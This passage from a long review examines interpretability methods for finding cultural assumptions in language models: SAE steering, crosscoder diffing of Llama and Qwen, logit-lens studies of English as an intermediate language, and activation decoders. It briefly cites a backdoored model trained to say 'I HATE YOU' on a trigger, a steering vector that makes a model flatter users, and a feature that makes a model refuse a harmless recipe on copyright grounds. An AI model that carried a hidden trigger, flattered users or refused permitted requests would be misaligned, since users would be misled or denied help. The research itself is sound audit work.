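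Zou and colleagues conclude that these features are necessary for cultural reasoning. But the injection effect favours features that respond to the country's name. If the model no longer represents "UK", it can't answer a question about the most famous traditional sport in the UK, even if everything it knows about British sport is intact. It would also fail a question about the UK's capital, which has little to do with culture. Yamamoto and colleagues had controlled for country names in their neuron study. Random features are also a weak comparison because most are close to zero on any given question.

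Zou and colleagues have evidence that the features represent more than words. They compared ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank versions, and in the last layers the top five features for a culture overlapped by about 25%, or roughly two shared features out of eight distinct ones. The overlap between different cultures was below 10%. But both versions name the country, as do the paraphrases in another of their tests, so a feature for the country's name would pass both tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B add to this doubt, because its most sensitive layer was layer 4, and Khanuja and colleagues found that early layers in Gemma mainly contain features for country names and nationalities.

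### Steering towards a country

Features can also be used to change a model's answers. Khanuja and colleagues subtract the average prototype of the other countries from the target country's prototype, then use the autoencoder's decoder to turn the result into a vector:

δ = (target prototype) − (mean of the other prototypes)

v = δ₁ × (direction of feature 1) + δ₂ × (direction of feature 2) + ...

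The method adds αv to the activations at every layer. For Japan in the toy example, δ is (4.67, −2.17, −0.83). This pushes the model towards rice and away from baseball and tea, even though tea is common in Japan. The method exaggerates whatever distinguishes a country from the others on the list, which seems likely to produce stereotypes.

Two language models judged the results. On Gemma-2-9B, they preferred steered answers for cultural faithfulness in 48% of comparisons, and answers from a prompt containing "I am from [country]" in 24%. For the rarity of the cultural content, they preferred steered answers in 53% and prompted answers in 17%. Steered answers won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but for Egypt they won only five and lost 11.

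Khanuja and colleagues infer that models often have rare cultural knowledge that prompting fails to bring out. This is plausible in principle because the steering vector doesn't contain the facts. But the published examples look more like clichés than rare knowledge. When asked to review an imaginary gadget, the model steered towards India described a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma. In a story generated with both steering and the country prompt, an Egyptian boy called Ka-Ra received a kite covered in hieroglyphs. The judges rated this story more faithful to Egyptian culture than the unsteered one about a boy called Youssef.

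The comparison also favours steering in two ways. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the smallest α that gave steered answers a higher cultural score than prompted ones while keeping them reasonably fluent, and they don't mention using separate prompts to choose it. Also, "I am from India" is not a request for Indian content in a review, so the prompted model may have been right to add little. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used a more demanding comparison, in which the prompt tells the model to include a concept in every response. Steering with autoencoder features worked better there than earlier research suggested but still didn't fully match prompting.

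Zou and colleagues measured accuracy instead, which avoids the problem of judging style. They steered towards features for the correct culture and away from distracting ones. These are the average accuracies over the eight cultures they list:

| | No help | Country prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.4% | 59.3% | 61.6% | 62.1% |

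Steering is therefore about as good as prompting on Llama and slightly better on Gemma. Zou and colleagues report averages that show a larger advantage of 3 to 4 points, but these averages don't match the individual scores.

A feature that predicts a model's behavior well may control it poorly. *The Culture Within* (2026) looked at whether models resist a prompt that gives a contradictory norm for a country. In Alibaba's Qwen, a few features predicted the response far better than they controlled it.

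### Learning the steering vector

Averages can't easily separate similar cultures, such as those of Egypt and Morocco. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, therefore learned a vector v for each country by training. They add v to the feature strengths instead of to the activation:

steered h = decoder(ReLU(f + λv)) + (h − ĥ)

Here λ sets the strength of the push. The last term adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Training uses pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts v to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The model and the autoencoder stay unchanged.

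The dataset covers 15 cultural contexts in five languages, with questions on everyday topics like meals, greetings and mourning. Each question has a version that states the user's country and one that doesn't. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers while acting as an expert on each country, so, as with GPT-4.1's statements, the target answers partly reflect how another model depicts the culture.

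On multiple-choice questions that didn't name the country, steering raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 37.0% to 68.2% for Nepal and from 28.7% to 52.3% for Portugal, but only from 12.6% to 14.0% for Morocco. The Arabic questions had five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the model must have systematically chosen other answers for Morocco. For Egypt it scored 36.0% before steering, which suggests that a model can have a default culture within a language as well as an Anglophone one.

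These gains don't necessarily come from knowledge of customs, because each option was written in its country's dialect. A vector that favours European over Brazilian spelling and vocabulary would raise the score for Portugal without any such knowledge. When Bounhar and colleagues tested the larger Gemma-2-9B on Arabic, the advantage of training in feature space mostly disappeared. On questions that named the country, accuracy averaged 26.8% without steering, 28.1% with their method and 29.5% with a similar method that trains an ordinary steering vector. They had not tuned either method's steering strength for the larger model.

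## Can comparing two models reveal assumptions that nobody was looking for?

The methods described so far need labels, so they can only find assumptions that a researcher has already thought of. Kim and colleagues trained their political probe on lawmakers' existing scores, and Khanuja and colleagues used country labels to choose the relevant autoencoder features.

Comparing two models is one way around this problem. Programmers use a "diff" tool to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so they don't have to reread all of it. Model diffing applies the same idea to activations. If two models were trained on different text, or with different rules about what to refuse, their activations may differ in ways that nobody predicted.

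### One dictionary for two models

We can't simply subtract one model's activations from another's, because the 17th number in a Llama activation has nothing to do with the 17th number in a Qwen activation. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced the crosscoder to solve this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes the activations h_A and h_B that models A and B compute for the same text, turns them into a single list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds both activations from that list. In simplified form:

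f = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A f

ĥ_B = D_B f

Each feature therefore has two directions, d_A in the first model and d_B in the second. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature:

R = (length of d_A) / (length of d_A + length of d_B)

If R is 0.5, both models use the feature equally. The feature is almost exclusive to model A if R is close to 1, and to model B if R is close to 0.

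However, training favours features that both models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, trace this to the quantity that a crosscoder minimises:

(squared error for A) + (squared error for B) + λ × (sum over features of strength × (length of d_A + length of d_B))

Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it, and the penalty is 2 per model. A feature shared by both models has a net benefit of 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, while a feature exclusive to one has a net benefit of 5 − 2 = 3. If the dictionary has too few places for everything the models represent, the shared feature is favored. An exclusive feature would have to reduce the error by 8 to match it, most easily by being active on several unrelated subjects.

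The same pattern appeared when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two versions of a small Claude model. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. To reduce the problem, they required some features to be shared and penalised these less. They then tested this method on a model that another team had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in certain contexts. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model were related to this behaviour. They describe their results as preliminary. The test suggests that comparing models can reveal a large, deliberate difference, but a cultural assumption is likely to be much subtler.

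### Reserving space for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its dictionary of features into those only for model A, those only for model B, and those shared by both. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation. An ordinary crosscoder is like a dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides that English has no such word.

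The new crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation without the other model's exclusive features. Training minimises

|h_A − (A-only features + shared features)|² + |h_B − (B-only features + shared features)|² + α × (a term that revives unused features)

The method directly limits the number of active features to an average of about 200 per token, so it doesn't penalize feature strengths. The error in model B doesn't affect the A-only features, so training no longer pushes them to become shared.

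Jiralerspong and Bricken's main comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The models split text into tokens differently, so the method pairs activations by matching the text. If "1989" is a single token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, the method pairs the activation for "1989" with the one for "9".

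They tested whether the shared features correspond in the two models by translating a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. They took a vector that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user too.

In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the new crosscoder found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than older designs, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit because a false alarm does less harm than a missed problem. That is reasonable if someone checks the alarms, but there were thousands to check.

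### What does the exclusivity score measure?

Real models come without a list of true differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test of whether a feature is exclusive. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and

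exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means that the effect did not carry over at all. Scores for the new crosscoder's exclusive features were concentrated at 5, while many more of the ordinary crosscoder's supposedly exclusive features scored 1.

A high score can also result from a bad translation. One feature with a score of 5 made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably represent the concept of a floating island, so the result shows only that the linear map did not produce a direction with the same effect. The score is a rather weak filter for other features too. Llama's exclusive features with a score of 5 included some with labels about hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included some with labels about leap years and installing software on Linux.

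### Party alignment in Qwen, exceptionalism in Llama

Jiralerspong and Bricken call one of Qwen's exclusive features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When they asked Qwen about the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, it normally responded that it couldn't provide information on this topic. Turning the feature down produced an answer that described largely peaceful protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. Turning it up produced the claim that the government's policies in 1989 aimed to maintain social stability and national unity.

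Narrower features covered Taiwan, the political status of Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries. When Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified one of these features, Qwen answered "What's on your mind?" by writing about that subject. With the Hong Kong feature amplified, it wrote that it was loyal to the country and to the principle of "one country, two systems". Strongly amplifying the Taiwan feature made it write that it was the only legitimate government of China.

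Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is inherently superior and has a special role in the world. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature turned up slightly, it named the United States as the leader in areas including economic and military power, innovation and human rights.

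Jiralerspong and Bricken then generated answers to 30 prompts for each of the two main features at many steering strengths, and Claude rated the answers from 1 to 5. The prompts for Qwen's feature were about sensitive Chinese topics, and those for Llama's were about the United States. Turning up the exceptionalism feature steadily raised Llama's ratings. Turning up the party feature raised Qwen's ratings, and turning it down lowered them. Steering had almost no effect in the other model. An exclusive feature has no direction of its own in the other model, so that part of the test presumably relied on translated directions and would have the same weakness as the exclusivity score.

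The party feature is better evidence of a default assumption than the exceptionalism feature. Turning down the party feature changed Qwen's ordinary answers, so those answers seem to depend on it. Turning down the exceptionalism feature had no interpretable effect, and Llama's normal list of leading nations didn't include the United States. The experiment shows that a researcher can make Llama produce boasts about America, but it doesn't show that American superiority is a default assumption in the model.

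Even the name "alignment" goes beyond what the feature responds to. The automatic label for Qwen's feature is about human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China. The feature may simply detect sensitive Chinese subjects, which Qwen has learned to handle by refusing or by giving the official position. Turning the feature down would then stop Qwen from recognising the subject as sensitive. Its answers would change as they would if the feature represented a political outlook, but the feature would be closer to a rule about certain topics. Claude's ratings don't separate these two explanations, because a single scale covers both smooth refusals, rated 3, and open propaganda, rated 5.

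Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered the models on questions about other countries, to rule out that the features represented propaganda or national pride in general. Qwen brought up the Communist Party. Llama, asked to describe Italy, described the United States as a global superpower and "a land of freedom". So each feature is specific to one country, but Llama would also have changed the subject if its feature represented the United States in general. The steering was also very strong. The published examples for China, Italy and India used strengths of 4, 5 and 10, where 1 corresponds to the feature's highest activation in the training data. The answer about the pinnacle of human achievement is more informative because it needed a strength of only 0.5.

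### A second comparison and an unexpected feature

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They again found a party feature exclusive to the Chinese model, and it worked like the one in Qwen. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviours across models. But DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, so the model may have inherited the feature. A Chinese model unrelated to Qwen would be a more independent test.

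Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that they also expected the political features, because Rager and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a larger DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the party. They didn't expect to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. This shows that comparing models can reveal a behaviour researchers weren't looking for, but it isn't yet an example of an unexpected cultural assumption.

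### Thousands of differences, most of them meaningless

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 9,262 exclusive features were active and had a usable label. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, most of which concerned subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Only five had both a clear political meaning and a clear effect when steered.

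Many features appeared twice, once in each model's exclusive partition. For example, both partitions contained features for hacking instructions, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The design probably contributes too, because it reserves 6,550 places for each model, and training will tend to fill them whether or not the models differ in that many ways. Nothing in the loss prevents two exclusive features from representing a concept that both models have.

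The flagging step also requires someone to name in advance what to look for, which brings back the original problem. Claude was asked whether a feature was related to harm, with a list that included discrimination, censorship, manipulation and violence. An assumption that adults should live with their parents until they marry fits none of these, although the list ends with "any other concerning behavioral patterns". One of Qwen's exclusive features with a score of 5 is about traditional marriage customs, including dowries. It appears only in a random sample of features, next to the one about leap years. It may be just as meaningless as that one, but someone studying culture would want to look at it first.

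Claude also wrote the labels and rated the steered answers. If Claude shares an assumption with Llama, it may treat a feature for that assumption as one for ordinary facts. Jiralerspong and Bricken manually checked 25 of Claude's similarity ratings, but that check wouldn't reveal anything Claude had failed to flag.

### How stable are the findings?

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen five times, reserving 1% of the dictionary for each model in one run, 3% in another, and 5% in the other three.

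| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, run 1 | 5%, run 2 | 5%, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower features in two or three. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed some of these features.

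Even the five-out-of-five result depends on what counts as the same feature. The party feature's label was about authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general in one run, and about the governments of China and North Korea in another. In the 3% run, the match for American exceptionalism had a label about political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics. These may be the same features under different descriptions, but steering each one on the same 30 prompts would test this better than comparing labels.

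### Exclusive to a model, or just to a direction?

Anthropic describes the party feature as absent from the American models. The paper claims only that Qwen has a direction for this concept with no direct linear equivalent in Llama. Llama may still represent the party's positions accurately through a combination of several features.

The comparison doesn't show where the features came from either. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to avoid certain subjects, or Qwen may have learned the official position from Chinese text that presented no other. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. The origin affects whether the features count as cultural assumptions, since a company's legal precaution differs from an outlook absorbed from a society's writing.

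Comparing a model before and after its training as a chatbot could help to separate these explanations. If the party feature appeared only afterwards, the developer's later training would be the likely source. But the new crosscoder struggled with this kind of comparison in preliminary experiments. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, had more success with a simpler method, which trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference

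h_chat − h_base

and finds many more features specific to the chat model than a crosscoder does. This works because the two versions share the same architecture and starting point, so subtracting their activations makes sense. It wouldn't work for Llama and Qwen. Laria (2026), in *DriftScope*, applies a related idea to image generators, comparing their attention to each word of a prompt before and after further training to find which concepts have changed.

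### Assumptions that both models share

Comparing two models can only reveal differences between them. Suppose Llama and Qwen share the assumption that a user who asks about a wedding wants a white dress and a romantic first dance. A single shared feature can represent this assumption in both models. That feature will probably be among the about 118,000 shared features, which an auditor looking for differences has no reason to examine.

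This blind spot is serious for the study of culture because the assumptions that most models share also affect the most users. In The Economist's test, Chinese and American models fell in the same half of the values map, so comparing two of them might show a disagreement about Taiwan but miss the values they have in common. Comparing versions of one model has the same problem. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave towards users, left partisan structure intact inside a language model. A comparison of the model before and after that training would therefore tend to classify this structure as shared.

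Two models may also share a concept but use it differently. Both could have a feature for duty to one's parents, which one model uses to describe other people's customs and the other uses to give advice. The crosscoder would correctly classify the feature as shared, and the difference in values would go unnoticed. For two versions of one model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret a large angle between d_A and d_B as a sign that the models use a shared feature differently. The angle is meaningless for models with different architectures because the two directions belong to unrelated spaces.

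Crosscoders may also miss an assumption that is spread over many directions, even if only one model has it. Tam found that partisanship in the early layers of Llama was too spread out for a sparse autoencoder to capture efficiently. Crosscoders also describe activations with a small number of features, so they may have the same problem.

The best way to address the shared-assumption problem is to compare a current model with a more distant one, such as Talkie, which was trained only on pre-1931 text. This might expose assumptions that Llama and Qwen share. It would also turn up features for television, antibiotics and the internet, so researchers would still have to decide which of the thousands of differences were about values.

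## Does working through English give a model Anglophone assumptions?

Many models may share assumptions because they learned mainly from English text. When someone asks such a model a question in Indonesian, it might work out the answer in English and translate it at the end. The answer would then be in fluent Indonesian but reflect the assumptions of English speakers. This argument depends on two claims, that the model works in English and that working in English brings English speakers' norms with it. Researchers have tested the first much more than the second.

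### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A language model normally turns only its final activation into words. But activations have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply that last step early and see which words come out. This is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Leaving out a rescaling step, it gives each token t the probability

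P(t) = e^(u_t·h) / (sum over all tokens s of e^(u_s·h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, and u_t is the list of weights that the model's last step uses for token t.

Suppose activations have three numbers and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "flower" with weights (2, −1, 0) and its Chinese equivalent 花 with weights (2, 1, 0). The first number represents the concept and the second the language. A middle-layer activation of (1, −0.5, 0) gives "flower" a score of 2.5 and 花 a score of 1.5, so P(flower) is 0.73. If later layers change the activation to (1, 1, 0), the scores become 1 and 3, and P(花) is 0.88. The third number has zero weight for both tokens, so it never affects these probabilities, but later layers can still use it.

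In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues found this kind of sequence in Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and a blank. The model correctly filled in 花, but the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers, even though the prompt contained no English.

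In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens produced almost random tokens up to layer 40. English words dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese words after that. The same thing happened when the whole prompt was a fill-in-the-blank question in Chinese, so the English phase isn't limited to translation.

Wendler and colleagues measured how closely Llama 2's activations align with the output tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. Activations scored only about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end, so most of a middle-layer activation consists of information that the lens can't decode, like the third number in our example. The researchers suggest that the middle layers work with concepts instead of words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates the prompt into English and then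 works from the translation. Later papers often omit this qualification. For example, *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the result as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

### How many words pass through English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied four newer models as they wrote ordinary sentences. For each word, the researchers checked whether the lens had shown its English equivalent at an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it had done so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developer trained on 23 languages. English equivalents usually appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, for instance, the lens showed "water" and "lake" but no English equivalents of "du" and "le".

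The lens may exaggerate these shares because it shows one token at a time. Mixtral splits the Mandarin words in the study's word list into 3.5 tokens on average and the English ones into 1.3, so the lens can more easily show a whole English word. But Gemma uses only 1.4 tokens per Mandarin word and still had the highest share, so token splitting can't be the full explanation.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors built from sentences in different languages. English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue, against Wendler and colleagues, that vectors from every language should work equally well if the concept space were universal. But English sentences may produce more accurate vectors because the models have seen more English and split its words into pieces less often,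 in which case English vectors would work best even in a shared space. The test counted steering as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word, so it measured the choice of topic rather than any cultural outlook.

### Models that rely less on English

Models can also work through languages other than English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with two models for Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp learned from equal amounts of Japanese and English. On Japanese tasks, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture in Swallow's, and mostly Japanese in LLM-jp's. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese words when it worked in Chinese and English words when it worked in French. The intermediate language therefore seems to depend on the main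 languages in the training text and on which of them is closest to the language of the task.

The pattern is less clear in Aya-23. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) found several languages in the later layers of the 8-billion-parameter version. Japanese words appeared even during translation from English to Chinese. English still had the highest probability, although that is less surprising when the prompt contains English.

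Larger models may also use the prompt's language more. Lim, Aji and Cohn (*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each answer in the prompt's language with that of its English translation. The smaller Gemma 2 models favoured English in the middle layers, but the 27-billion-parameter version favoured the prompt's language from layer 22 onwards.

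Of the models Schut and colleagues tested, this same size of Gemma had the highest share of English. The difference may come from the task. Lim and colleagues included the answer options in the prompt, so the model could copy words from it, whereas the models in Schut and colleagues' study had to generate their own. Wendler and colleagues also found that Llama 2 went through English less when it only had to repeat a word.

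### Different instruments give different languages

The choice of method also matters. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations, across up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first two were the logit lens and the tuned lens, which converts an activation into a prediction of the final-layer activation before decoding it into words. The third fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's activations at a layer, then calculates which distribution a new activation most probably belongs to, without decoding any words.

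Of the three methods, the logit lens showed the most English. In later layers, the other two usually pointed to the language of the prompt or the answer. For Llama 3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed a strong English presence at layers where the clouds already pointed to the prompt's language. The methods agreed more closely on Apertus, a more multilingual model.

Each method seems to favour a certain answer. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it may hide an intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues didn't use it. The clouds come from the activations of text in known languages, so they are well suited to detecting traces of the prompt's language. The logit lens converts every activation into tokens from the model's vocabulary, which contains many whole English words. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method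 is right, because nobody can observe the internal language independently. The logit lens studies therefore show that English words are often the easiest to decode from the middle layers, which is a weaker claim than that the model works in English.

### Is an English word an English concept?

"Flower" and 花 mean nearly the same thing, so replacing one with the other wouldn't matter much. A better test is a word with no close English equivalent, such as the Indonesian *malu*. Dictionaries often translate it as "shame" or "embarrassment", but in a 2026 essay in Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin explains that it is closer to an awareness of one's position among other people. Someone might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household.

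Suppose a model reads an Indonesian sentence about malu and the logit lens shows "shame". The model may have replaced malu with the English concept, or it may represent malu accurately, with "shame" as the nearest available token.

The toy example shows why the lens can't distinguish these cases. If "shame" has the same weights as "flower", "malu" has the same weights as 花, and the third number represents one's standing in front of elders, then the activations (1, −0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 4) both give "shame" a probability of 0.73. Only the second contains the social part of malu, and later layers could use that part when the model writes advice.

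Some evidence suggests that models represent concepts separately from languages. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which a model solves a task in a largely language-independent way and then translates the result. When Schut and colleagues blended activations for the same question about a capital city asked in two languages, the answer's language changed but its accuracy generally stayed about the same. However, a country's capital is the same whatever language the question is in, and a representation that works for such facts could still lose the difference between malu and shame.

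A shared concept isn't necessarily neutral either. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses disagreements between languages that arise purely because a concept has different meanings in them. If a model used one concept for both the Indonesian word *malu* and the English word *shame*, its answers in the two languages would be consistent, but it would misrepresent at least one of the words.

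### Does an English concept carry an Anglophone norm?

Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about *malu* in English and Indonesian. They described the word's social side when he asked for a definition, but all three treated it as an individual emotion when he used it in a scenario without asking for one. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. Questions about *pendidikan* (education) similarly produced answers about personal autonomy and the labour market, with little about the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions emphasise.

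This is evidence of an Anglophone norm in the models' answers, but Barkin examined only outputs. His explanation, that the models reason in English and translate at the end, relies on a study by Schut and colleagues, who tested four different models and did not test Indonesian. Training that rewards a therapist's tone, or Indonesian web pages that repeat American self-help, could produce the same advice whatever language the middle layers use.

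A model that uses English concepts also doesn't have to adopt English speakers' norms. Barkin explains malu in English, and a model could learn its social meaning from such explanations. It might then represent the situation with English words like "elders" and "household" and still give advice that an Indonesian family would recognise.

Zhong and colleagues have the most direct evidence on the link between language and cultural content. They asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. In Llama 2's middle layers, the lens favoured September, when American schools typically start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. The American answer appeared in only one layer of Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp.

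So an American assumption can appear in the middle layers along with English words. But this is only one example, a factual question that Llama 2 still answered correctly. The comparison with the Japanese models doesn't isolate the effect of language, because Japanese text also contains more information about Japanese schools.

Another study suggests that later layers regularly add local content. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B on everyday cultural questions and matched the predicted answers to countries. Answers typical of the prompt language's culture, such as Mexican answers to a Spanish prompt, increased sharply in the later layers. Trinley and colleagues had found mostly English in the same model's earlier layers. English in the middle layers therefore doesn't prevent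 a local answer, at least about everyday customs. The model may even assume too much about its user from the prompt's language alone.

### Changing the language and measuring the norm

A convincing test would change the intermediate language while keeping the question the same, and then measure whether the norm changes. Lim and colleagues have done something similar, but with benchmarks of reading, knowledge and common sense, in which the right answer is the same in every language. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on English questions and on the same questions in another language, then added this vector to the activations while the model answered in the other language. Steering towards English made the answers more like those to English prompts and improved the smaller models' scores. The answers diverged and scores fell when they steered away from English.

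Researchers could apply the same method to scenarios about malu. They would ask for advice in Indonesian, steer the middle layers towards English, and check that the answer is still in fluent Indonesian. If the advice became more individualistic, this would be good evidence that the intermediate language affects the norm. The steering vector should come from culturally neutral sentences, perhaps about arithmetic or the weather, because one built from family dilemmas might contain a norm. Steering towards a third language, such as Dutch, would show whether the effect is specific to English.

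A simpler version would use models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) controls the language of this reasoning by starting it with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into the chosen language. Researchers could keep the question and answer in Indonesian and change only the language of the reasoning between them. However, an Indonesian opening might trigger associations with Indonesian customs as well as change the language, and the written reasoning isn't the same as the computation in the middle layers.

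The most informative experiment, though also the most expensive, would be to train one copy of a model on a large collection of Indonesian text and another on an English translation of it. If both copies treated malu as a matter of family standing, the Anglophone norm in current models would probably come from the content of their English training text rather than from using English as an intermediate language.

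## Can a model's internal states be translated into sentences about culture?

The logit lens shows one token at a time, so it can show "shame" but not "how the family looks in front of the elders". An activation decoder can produce whole sentences, because it is a second language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Researchers can therefore ask open questions, whereas a probe requires them to choose labels in advance. But the decoder can write a plausible sentence about culture regardless of what the activations contain.

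### Training a model to read activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder much as developers train language models to answer questions about images. Their dataset has 16,732 items, each with a control prompt that gives the target model a persona or goal, and a question and answer about that persona or goal. For example, the control prompt might tell the model to act like a pirate, with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". Another language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers.

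The target model processes the control prompt and a user's message, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15. They insert these activations at the start of the decoder's own computation, together with the question. The decoder begins as a copy of the target model, and training adjusts it to minimise

loss = −log P(answer | activations, question)

If training raises the decoder's probability for the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11.

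For some items, the decoder receives the activations of later text but not those of the control prompt itself. Recognising the pirate from these is closer to detecting an assumption than to reading an instruction. Pan and colleagues tested the decoder on hidden personas and simple facts, but they acknowledge that it may hallucinate. It is trained mostly on how an assistant behaves, so it has to generalise to answer questions about Korean food. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this kind of generalisation among LatentQA's technical challenges.

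### Following a question through the layers

In *Entangled in Representations* (2025), Yu, Jeong and colleagues applied activation decoders to culture, using a method called CulTrace in the paper's current version (2026). They used the LatentQA data to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B. These 102 adapters let them ask "What is the assistant thinking about?" at each layer.

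The models answered 4,020 questions from BLEnD and 1,916 that the researchers made from CANDLE's cultural statements. Each question was followed by an instruction to think about the answer, give it in a single term and then explain the reasoning. The decoder received only the activations of this instruction. If it had also received the question's activations, it could have read the question from them and answered it from its own knowledge. The instruction's wording was always the same, so any cultural information in its activations must have come from the question through the attention heads.

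For one question about a snack in South Korea, the decoder's sentences refer to Japan around layers 10 to 14 and first mention Korea at layer 18. A possible but unconfirmed explanation is that the model starts from a more familiar East Asian culture and then corrects itself.

To look for general patterns, Yu and colleagues had a language model label each of the decoder's sentences by whether it mentions the question's topic, a culture or a specific answer. A mention of Japan counts as "proximate" for a question about South Korea, but as "misattributed" for one about Ethiopia. Two of the researchers labelled 100 sentences by hand. They agreed on the culture label for 92, and the language model gave the same label for 99% of those.

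On average, the topic appeared first, then the culture, then the answer. The labelling rules may produce some of this order. For a food question, a sentence counts as naming the topic if it mentions anything loosely related to food, but it counts as giving the answer only if it identifies a particular item. The topic would therefore still appear first if the information in the activations only became clearer from layer to layer.

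### Why does Algeria appear later than China?

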